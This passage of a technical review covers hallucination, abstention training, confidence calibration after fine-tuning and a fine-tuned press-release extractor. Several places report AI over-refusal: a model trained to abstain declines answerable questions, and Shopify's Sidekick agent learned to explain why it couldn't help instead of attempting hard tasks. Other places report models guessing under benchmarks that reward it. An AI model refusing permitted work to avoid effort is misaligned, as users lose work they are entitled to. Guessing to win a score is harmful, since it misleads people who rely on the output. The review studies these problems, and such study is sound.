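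Kang and colleagues therefore built a reward model from Llama 2 7B and trained it on text that Llama 2 7B had generated. On subjects unfamiliar to Llama, this text was mostly wrong and had low rewards, so the reward model learned to give low rewards when it lacked knowledge. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies to 64%, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53% with a reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5. For plot summaries, the shares were 80%, 45% and 54%. The same automated fact-checker labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning could come from learning the fact-checker's mistakes.

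### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Correct training answers can also damage knowledge that the model already had. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, demonstrated this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using short factual questions without any accompanying document. They first asked the base model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They used these to sort the questions into four categories:

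| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right at temperature zero | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right at temperature zero | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in some of the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

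They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, but the Unknown examples had lowered its accuracy on new questions. Accuracy fell further when the training set contained more of them.

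A simple formula fitted the accuracy in percent well:

`accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)`

By this formula, learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set costs about 0.8 percentage points.

The loss included facts the base model knew very well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on Unknown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When they trained only on MaybeKnown questions, it fell just from 98.4% to 97.5%, so long training alone doesn't explain the damage. The damage also spread to kinds of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

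Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general behaviour of giving answers its knowledge doesn't support. There may also be a more mechanical cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, where they could displace correct ones.

The experiment used a single model, and extraction differs from answering questions without a document. If a release states the province, the model can copy it without learning a new fact. The risk is greater for fields that annotators filled in from their own knowledge, such as a province inferred from an obscure village. Stopping training when accuracy on held-out documents peaks should avoid much of the harm.

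### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist because developers choose and tune models using tests that give points for a correct guess but none for a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response less credit than an answer with factual errors.

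As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t and a matching penalty in test questions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and at 60% it is 1.5. The second reward used by Kang and colleagues (+2, −3 and 0) is the 60% version with the points doubled.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much the scoring matters in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions without saying how they would score the answers. The last column below subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which amounts to deducting one point for each wrong answer.

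| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini did better than GPT-5-mini in the first test, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

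Telling models the scoring rule helps, but not enough. Four leading models from late 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, generally abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a language model has to produce some continuation, has no access to the world, and cannot detect internally when it lacks knowledge. They see "I don't know" as just another learned pattern, and argue that only an external check against verified facts can eliminate false answers. The experiments by Kang and colleagues support part of this, since their models did have to learn when to abstain. But changing only the reward made a model abstain more on unfamiliar questions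 than on familiar ones, which would be hard to explain if nothing inside the model reflected what it knew. An external check can still catch errors that remain after training, if a database covers the relevant facts.

A direct test of the incentive explanation gave mixed results. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in base models generally.

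Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase invented citations most where the incentive to invent them was strongest, but the data didn't show this. The models may just have learned to provide citations when asked. Naboulsi notes that proving that the reward caused the inventions would require changing it during training. Kang and colleagues did that for guessing and abstaining on short questions, so the causal evidence is stronger for that behavior than for invented citations.

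Other critics doubt that companies would adopt the remedy. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that frequent abstentions would harm the user experience. Stuff's version of the article adds that estimating certainty takes more computation than guessing. These objections matter less for extraction, where a person can check a blank field but a wrong province may go unnoticed.

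### How well abstention training works

To train a model to abstain, a developer first has to find out what it doesn't know. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly before training and unknown if it doesn't. Definitions differ considerably. If a base model gets a question right once in 12 attempts, Kang and colleagues count the question as unfamiliar, but Gekhman and colleagues count it as known. Sorting the questions can also take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model more than 15 million times, and a developer who switches to another base model has to sort the examples again, because its knowledge will be different.

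Gekhman and colleagues tested the method on a training set that was half Unknown questions, replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". They report how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right. Multiplying the two gives the shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown questions | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
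|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about five wrong answers for every right answer they removed. They also kept long training from making the answers less reliable. When the model gave an answer instead of abstaining, the answer was right 61.8% of the time, both with early stopping and after long training.

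Losing these right answers is a mild form of over-refusal, where a model abstains on questions it could have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that abstention training can leave a model too cautious or still too ready to guess. Adding an option to abstain to the prompt can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that accuracy on answerable reasoning problems fell by 19.8 percentage points when the options included "Unknown". In 40.6% of cases where a model wrongly chose "Unknown", a separate program could still extract the correct answer from the model's reasoning. Replacing the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed abstention rates by at most 6.2 points, so the models were responding largely to the extra option's presence and much less to its meaning.

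Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues tested abstention on the same kinds of questions they had used in training. The evidence is less encouraging for other kinds. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning often fails to carry over to other subject areas, and that fine-tuning can weaken it. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on a benchmark of 20 datasets. The benchmark's report, *AbstentionBench* (2025), found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining.

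Training a model specifically to abstain can still help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain why, and the model improved at both. Larger models and stronger reasoning models without such training were not consistently better at recognizing these questions.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. It included 300 questions about features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, but gave the models only older wiki pages. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer was 4, but the pages listed only other kinds of horse armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said the item didn't exist and would therefore provide 0 points, which would look like a real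 value in a table of extracted data.

A model's size and release date had no significant link with how often it admitted that it lacked the answer. When given five related wiki passages that didn't contain the answer, models admitted this significantly more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When they could request up to two more rounds of passages, they admitted it significantly less often than with the first five alone in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

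## Confidence scores before and after fine-tuning

When a model fills in a field instead of abstaining, a confidence score can show a person which values to check, but only if the score still tracks accuracy after fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree. One found that models trained to be assistants are clearly worse calibrated than their base models. The other tuned models on single tasks and found that calibration sometimes improved and sometimes worsened.

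### Base models and assistants

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each in a smaller and a larger size. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They counted every option as a separate prediction, not just the most likely one.

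They ran the tuned models once with the same plain prompt as the base models and once with the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. These are the averages over the six models:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

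After fine-tuning, accuracy rose a little, but the expected calibration error (ECE) more than tripled. Most of that increase came from fine-tuning and only a small part from the template. Calibration worsened in all six models, but by very different amounts. With the template, the ECE of the larger Llama rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of the smaller Gemma from 0.062 to 0.421.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model assigns higher confidence to an answer that appears to be its own. They placed one of the four options in the conversation, either as the assistant's reply or inside the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was in that option. They repeated this for every option, so the supposed reply was often one the model would not have chosen. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true", as a percentage the model wrote, and as a choice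 from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The gap also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. Its size depended heavily on the model. When the models chose a phrase, the gap was 2.5 points for the larger Llama and 46.1 points for the larger Qwen. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

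Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test extraction, but a developer could apply their finding by sending a finished record back in a new message, as if someone else had written it, and asking how likely each value is to be right. Presenting answers as someone else's reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options per question is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to 198% to 315% for the "own" answers and 135% to 243% for the user's.

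### Models tuned on a single task

Tuning a model for extraction is narrower than turning it into an assistant, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers tuning closer to the extraction case. It tests six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a given passage (SQuAD), and school mathematics (GSM8K). They computed 12 confidence scores for each combination of model and task, for 216 configurations in all.

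Six of the scores use token probabilities, such as the average log probability of the tokens in the output. Three others compare several outputs for the same input, with disagreement indicating low confidence. The researchers generated these outputs using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The remaining three combine both approaches.

A translation is seldom simply right or wrong, so the study measured how well each score ranks outputs by quality. A program discards the outputs one by one, least confident first, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

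`PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)`

If the three areas are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.80, the PRR is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a ranking worse than random gets a negative value.

After fine-tuning, the PRR was lower in 112 configurations and higher in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the decreases and 47 of the increases were statistically significant. The PRR also depended on the length of training, sometimes dropping by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers conclude that nobody should use a confidence score on a fine-tuned model without testing it again.

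That is good advice, but the even split is probably weak evidence of how often scores get worse. Some of the 12 scores rise when the model is more confident, while others, such as entropy, rise when it is less confident. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. The count doesn't seem to correct for this difference in direction.

A further test shows the problem clearly. The researchers used the scores to pick out correct answers to questions about common misconceptions. For Qwen 2.5, the AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.687 to 0.553, which they counted as a loss. The AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.317 to 0.461, which they counted as a gain. But when entropy is reversed so that high values mean confidence, its AUROC falls from 0.683 to 0.539, almost the same loss as for token probability.

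Taken alone, the average token probability ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. This improvement is hard to interpret because, the researchers warn, an untuned model may just be continuing the text instead of attempting the task. They therefore also compared each model after one pass through the training data with the finished model. Between these two points, the PRR fell in 110 of the 216 configurations, but only two of the decreases were significant.

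They then compared individual outputs, again using the model after one training pass and the finished model. When they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, the average token probability rose while quality fell on 51% of the test questions, and the reverse happened on 12%. Most of the other models also leaned towards overconfidence by this measure, although Flan-T5 leaned strongly towards underconfidence on translation. Scores based on disagreement between outputs leaned towards underconfidence. That finding is less certain because the example score they analysed rises with doubt, so unless they reversed its sign, a more consistent model would look less confident.

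### Level and ranking

The two studies differ in the kind of training, the tasks and the measure. Instruction tuning often includes rewards based on human preferences, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave confident answers higher scores, right or wrong. The single-task models learned only from example answers.

The difference in measure matters most for anyone using the scores. ECE measures calibration, while PRR measures discrimination, for which only the order of the scores counts. In this invented example, a model gives the same four answers before and after fine-tuning:

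| | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Confidence after | 90% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 94% |

Half the answers are right both before and after fine-tuning. Average confidence matched accuracy before fine-tuning but was 44 percentage points too high afterwards. The PRR is 1 in both cases. After fine-tuning, a developer who has a person check the least confident half of the records would still catch both errors, but one who accepts every record with a confidence of at least 90% would catch neither.

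Fine-tuning can therefore make a model overconfident without making its confidence scores useless. The evidence that it causes overconfidence is fairly consistent, especially for instruction tuning. Whether it makes the scores better or worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones depends on the model, the task and the type of score.

### Why a single right answer pushes confidence up

The training penalty explains much of the rise in confidence. For each token k in the vocabulary, the penalty changes with the token's score z_k like this:

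`∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k`

Here p_k is the token's current probability, and y_k is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for every other token. If the correct token has a probability of 66.5%, the derivative is −0.335, so training raises its score. At 99% the derivative is −0.01, so training still raises the score, but by less. It also keeps lowering the scores of all other tokens. These changes stop only when the probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, even if the document leaves real doubt about the answer.

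The earlier finding that the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the training answers holds only while the model can't tell the examples apart. After enough passes over the training data, it can memorize the answer to each one. Suppose some releases are too vague to support more than a guess at the province, and the right answer is Kandahar for 70% of them and Helmand for the rest. The table compares a model that has learned these frequencies with one that has memorized the training answers. On new releases, both favour the right province 70% of the time.

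| Model | Confidence in its answer | Penalty on training releases | Penalty on new releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the frequencies | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Memorized the answers | 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training lowers the penalty only on the training releases, so it favours the second model. The developer will notice the problem only by checking the model's confidence on documents held back from training.

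Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed this pattern in Llama3-8B fine-tuned on science exam questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They also tracked an image classifier's confidence on two groups of images, those it classified with high confidence early in training and those it classified with low confidence. Its confidence on the second group gradually approached its confidence on the first.

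Stopping training early therefore helps calibration and protects older knowledge, although the best stopping point may differ for each. Xie and colleagues propose keeping a frozen copy of the early model and penalizing later versions for drifting from its predictions. This resembles the replay method described earlier, but it aims to preserve the model's uncertainty rather than its general skills.

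### Typical records and true records

Since fine-tuning makes braces and field names almost certain for any document, it can raise a score that averages over the whole record. Suppose a record has 80 such format tokens and 20 tokens that belong to values:

| | Average log probability, format tokens | Average log probability, value tokens | Score for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.5 | −0.8 | 57% |
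| After fine-tuning | −0.001 | −0.8 | 85% |

The score is the exponential of the average log-probability over all 100 tokens. It rises by 28 points although the model assigns no higher probability to any value. A record made from the birthday-party release could get a high score in the same way.

Scoring each value separately avoids this, but a value can also be probable because it was common in training, as with blind guesses. If 95% of the training records have `airstrike` set to false, the model may give "false" a probability of about 95% without any evidence in the release. That may be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary release, but for one from a different war or about a birthday party, it only reflects how common "false" was in the training records.

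*Confident in a Confidence Score* provides some evidence that confidence tracks how close an input is to the training data, as well as answer quality. For BART and Flan-T5, the researchers used the models' internal representations to find the training example most similar to each test input. They calculated PRR with this similarity in place of answer quality. For average token probability, BART's PRR was 0.10 to 0.21 on SQuAD and 0.12 to 0.32 on mathematics, depending on the number of passes. Flan-T5 showed a similar link on SQuAD but none on mathematics, and neither model showed a clear positive link on translation. The effect is small, and the researchers reported it only for the two oldest and smallest models.

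### Confidence far from the training data

A model's confidence may stay high even on documents unlike its training data, and an older result from image recognition shows why. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a network almost certain of its prediction.

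A ReLU network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. With two categories, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. A higher temperature only delays this rise in confidence, because it divides the gap by a fixed number.

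Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary images unlike those used in training. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on new pictures of the same kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers, and 83% on noise. Equal confidence in all ten categories would be 10%. These results don't follow directly from the proof, because pixel values have an upper limit. To reach 99.9% confidence on noise, the researchers typically had to multiply the pixel values by about eight, which no longer gives a valid image.

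The proof carries over to language models even less well. Text can't be multiplied by a number, because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Language models also rescale their internal vectors, a step called layer normalization. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step bounds the expected outputs of an infinitely wide network, however far the input is from the training data. In transformers, the design behind most language models, some information bypasses the normalization inside the layers. But according to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), a final normalization limits the values that the output step receives.

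Even limited scores can produce high confidence, since a gap of 5 between two scores is enough for 99.3%. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that models tuned with ordinary LoRA on one set of questions were significantly overconfident on very different ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports the same for a version of Mistral-7B tuned on preferences between answers. Adjusting the temperature afterwards only partly corrected this.

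Changing the fine-tuning method can improve calibration. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns a range of possible values for each entry in the two LoRA matrices instead of a single value. A program can then draw several versions of the model and treat disagreement between them as doubt. This reduced ECE by up to 84% and took about 20% more training time than ordinary LoRA. The paper also reports strong calibration on data unlike the training set, but its tests covered reasoning, mathematics and ordinary text, not extraction.

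### Penalizing confident errors

Abumelha (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, tried a remedy on an extraction task. Medical students had written notes on ten exam cases, and the model, Mistral Nemo, had to find listed features in them, such as a symptom or its absence. The training had two phases:

1. The model learns from notes and the features that experts marked in them, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
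2. The model extracts features from the notes again, and a program computes its confidence from the token probabilities. If the model is wrong and its confidence is above a threshold, which rises from 0.6 to 0.7 during training, the program adds a penalty.

The total penalty in the second phase also counts features the model missed:

`L = L_tokens + 0.2 × L_invented + 0.5 × L_missed`

The main test used 1,839 notes with 20,360 marked features. In every version, a program discarded extracted features that it couldn't match to the note.

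| Model | Invented features | Missed features |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with worked examples in the prompt | 3,081 | 6,376 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes | 465 | 957 |
| Both phases, 700 notes | 311 | 708 |

The full method removed 90% of the invented features, but ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes had already removed 85%. The result in the last row also comes from training on seven times as many notes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. In a fairer comparison, with 100 notes for both versions, the second phase raised the F1 score from 0.942 to 0.960. F1 combines the share of extracted features that are right with the share of marked features found.

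Extraction quality rose from 0.819 to 0.986 over five training passes through the 100 notes, but average confidence stayed at 0.84. The expected calibration error (ECE) unexpectedly rose from 0.060 to 0.147, this time because the model was underconfident. Abumelha considers underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in medicine, because an unnecessary check does less harm than an unnoticed error.

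But the scores may not help much in choosing what to check. After the last pass, features with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 had an average quality of at least 0.93, compared with 0.98 for those above 0.9. A reviewer who started with the less confident group would mostly find correct features.

Abumelha tested the method with only one model and one dataset. The training and test notes were different but came from the same exam and covered the same ten cases. The results therefore don't show whether the penalty would keep confidence low on a hospital discharge letter, or even on a student's note about a new case.

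## A press-release extractor and documents from outside its training set

The ISAF records in the earlier examples come from Alex Strick van Linschoten, who labelled the whole collection by hand and published a report based on such releases in 2011. In 2024 he used the labels to fine-tune small language models to do the same labelling. *Finetuning my first LLM(s) for structured data extraction with axolotl* (Strick van Linschoten, 2024) describes training on 4,098 releases and holding back 724 for testing. Each training example listed the allowed event types, provinces and armed groups, followed by the release and the finished record.

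*My finetuned models beat OpenAI's GPT-4* (Strick van Linschoten, 2024) compared seven fine-tuned models with three of OpenAI's general models on the 724 test releases. The table gives the number of correct values for six of the ten models.

| Model | Start date | Province |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 636 (88%) | 711 (98%) |
| Solar, fine-tuned | 649 (90%) | 704 (97%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 646 (89%) | 704 (97%) |
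| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 492 (68%) | 595 (82%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 522 (72%) | 645 (89%) |
| GPT-4o | 527 (73%) | 649 (90%) |

Mistral 7B had the highest average score over 13 fields, closely followed by Solar and Llama 3. Even TinyLlama, a far smaller model, beat the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. But another fine-tuned version of Mistral responded to the first test release with just "1", and it got no date or province right in the whole test. Since 1 is valid JSON, a program that checked only for valid JSON would have accepted that response.

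### What the small models had learned

The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples labelled by one annotator, Strick van Linschoten, while the GPT models had only a prompt with some of his rules and one worked example. For instance, he used the term "kill-capture raid" in a particular way, but the prompt asked whether an event was such a raid without explaining his usage. The GPT models did poorly on that field.

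They scored almost as well as the fine-tuned models on the number of people killed. The prompt gave rules for turning words into counts: "a couple" means two, "several" at least three, "numerous" at least four, and "a large number" at least five. If a release reports several insurgents killed and later several more, the minimum is therefore six. A reader couldn't work out from the releases alone that "numerous" should be recorded as four. Strick van Linschoten suspects that these rules explain the close scores, although he didn't test the prompt without them.

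The first test release shows how conventions affect the results. It reports that troops killed a Taliban leader in Ghazni province, and its event type is labeled "insurgentskilled". GPT-4 Turbo gave "captureandkill", while Mistral 7B, Solar, Llama 3 and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo all matched the label. But those four also marked the event as a kill-capture raid, which is wrong according to the label. GPT-4o gave "insurgentskilled" in a trial run and both event types in the full run, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. Both answers counted as fully correct, because the score was the share of the right types that a model found, with no deduction for extra ones.

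A model that learns an annotator's conventions can also learn the annotator's mistakes. The worked example in the GPT prompt is a press release dated 19 February 2011 that describes an event "today", but its record gives the event's date as 18 February. This error may have led the GPT models to get other dates wrong. According to *All the things I learned while trending on Hacker News* (2024), a reader found more releases with wrong date labels.

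Spelling may also have favoured the fine-tuned models. In *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), Strick van Linschoten counts 197 labels that spell a province "paktya" and calls that spelling the outlier, since the other labels use "paktia". The 2024 prompt listed only "paktya", and a province had to match its label exactly to count as correct. A GPT model that followed the prompt would lose the point whenever the label was "paktia", while a fine-tuned model could learn the usual spelling from its training examples.

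The GPT models also ran at a temperature of 1, while most of the fine-tuned models ran at 0. Strick van Linschoten expected that more examples and rules in the prompt would raise the GPT models' scores. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning effectively conveys conventions that nobody has fully written down, but it is weaker evidence that the small models understood the releases better.

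General models have also improved since then. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that they could perform about as well as expert annotators on pathology and radiology reports from several institutions and in several languages, particularly when the fields were well defined.

### The birthday-party test

All 724 test releases came from the same collection as the training examples, so the scores don't measure how the models handle other texts. Strick van Linschoten therefore wanted to give the models a release about a birthday party and see whether they would invent an event. On 1 July 2024 he still listed this test as a next step, to be done with made-up texts about "something completely different". He also suspected that scores for the target group would fall if releases named armed groups absent from the training data.

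Strick van Linschoten's follow-up of 7 July 2024 contains no result for the out-of-domain test. In June 2026 he returned to the press releases to learn about reinforcement learning, but his two posts on that work, *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* and *My first RL environment*, don't contain one either. It is therefore unknown whether his models would have recorded the birthday party as a raid.

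The 2026 posts do show how a simple reward can discourage the response he hoped for. In both, the reward is the share of fields that match the label, and any output that isn't a JSON object scores zero, so a plain-text error message would score zero even if the release were about a birthday. Within a record, a wrong guess scores the same as a missing field, so guessing can only raise the score, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

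Strick van Linschoten raises this problem and suggests punishing invented values more than missing ones where the invented values do more harm. But a reward can also make a model give up too easily. He cites Shopify's Sidekick agent, which learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

### Notes from other hospitals

Other researchers have tested fine-tuned extractors on unfamiliar documents, but those documents differ less from the training data than the birthday party example does. They still contain the kind of information the model learned to extract.

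Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on clinical notes from two collections, MIMIC-III and MTSamples. The model had to mark entities, such as medical problems, tests and drugs, and relations, such as the link between a drug and its dose. To imitate hospitals that can't share patient data, the researchers trained separate LoRA matrices on each collection and combined only the matrices. They then tested the model on two other collections, from UT Physicians in Texas and from the i2b2 project, without further training. These are its F1 scores when an entity counts only if the model marks exactly the right words and gives the right type:

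| Notes | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (used in training) | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| UT Physicians (new) | 0.840 | 0.793 |
| i2b2 (new) | 0.860 | 0.740 |

The model found entities about as well in the new notes as in the familiar ones, but its relation scores fell by 7 and 12 points. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern for the much larger LLaMA-3-70B, trained on three collections. On i2b2, which was left out of training, it scored 0.872 for entities, within the range of 0.855 to 0.932 for the familiar collections, but only 0.744 for relations, below the familiar range of 0.795 to 0.937.

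BERT, an older and much smaller model, had a larger drop in its entity scores, from between 0.810 and 0.921 on the familiar collections to 0.798 on i2b2.

The two studies use the same four sources of notes, so they are not independent. Some of the i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC-III notes, so the i2b2 notes are not entirely foreign.

Li and colleagues found a larger drop at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system outside these collections. They annotated 291 sentences from four patient records there, and the model's entity score was 0.720. A version also trained on a third collection scored 0.730. That version's score rose to 0.854 when the researchers also accepted entities that overlapped with the right words, so many of its errors were about where an entity begins or ends. For example, the entity in "severe chest pain" may or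 may not include "severe". Annotators need a rule for such cases, and another group may choose a different one. Four patient records are also too few for a precise estimate.

Li and colleagues manually sorted 200 errors from the familiar and new collections combined, with none from Yale. Some errors fell into more than one category, and the table leaves out the rarer categories.

| Error | Share of the 200 errors |
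|---|---|
| Wrong beginning or end | 45% |
| Missed entity | 36% |
| Wrong type | 17% |
| Marked something that isn't an entity | 9% |

These are ordinary extraction errors, and the model missed entities four times as often as it marked something that wasn't an entity. But every collection was medical text, so the model had real entities to find and fewer chances to produce absurd ones.

### New topics and new types of entity

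A developer may also want to use an extractor on a new topic or for types of entities it has never labeled. Gu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Domain-Specific Information Extraction*, tested both changes with Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one model for computer science and another for chemistry, each on 8,000 extraction examples and then on a mixture of mostly general instructions. Every prompt defined the types to extract, so the models had definitions even for types that were new to them.

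Each of the six test sets contained 500 examples. In computer science, the familiar set covered artificial intelligence and the new-topic set covered other subfields. The table gives F1 scores for entities as percentages.

| Test set | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, familiar | 61.1 | 85.8 | 24.7 |
| Computer science, new topics | 60.2 | 80.9 | 20.7 |
| Computer science, new types | 52.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
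| Chemistry, familiar | 55.5 | 84.1 | 28.6 |
| Chemistry, new topics | 58.1 | 79.3 | 21.2 |
| Chemistry, new types | 63.2 | 80.5 | 17.3 |

Fine-tuning helped on all six, but less on new topics than on familiar text, and least on new types. On new types, the fine-tuned model scored 22.6 points lower than on familiar text in computer science, but only 3.6 points lower in chemistry.

The large drop in computer science could reflect the new types, different labelling rules, or both. Gu and colleagues built the familiar and new-topic sets with the same annotation process that had supplied 3,000 of the training examples. In that process, several language models label each text, and people settle the hardest disagreements. The sets with new types came from public datasets, which other annotators had labelled by their own rules.

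Gu and colleagues recovered part of the loss. They first trained the base model on a large amount of text from the field, which raised the score on new types in computer science from 63.2 to 65.7. They then added retrieval, a step that searches a store of labelled examples and puts similar ones into the prompt, which raised the score to 69.9. The store included training examples from the dataset they were testing on, so with retrieval the types were no longer completely new to the system.

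### The case for fine-tuning

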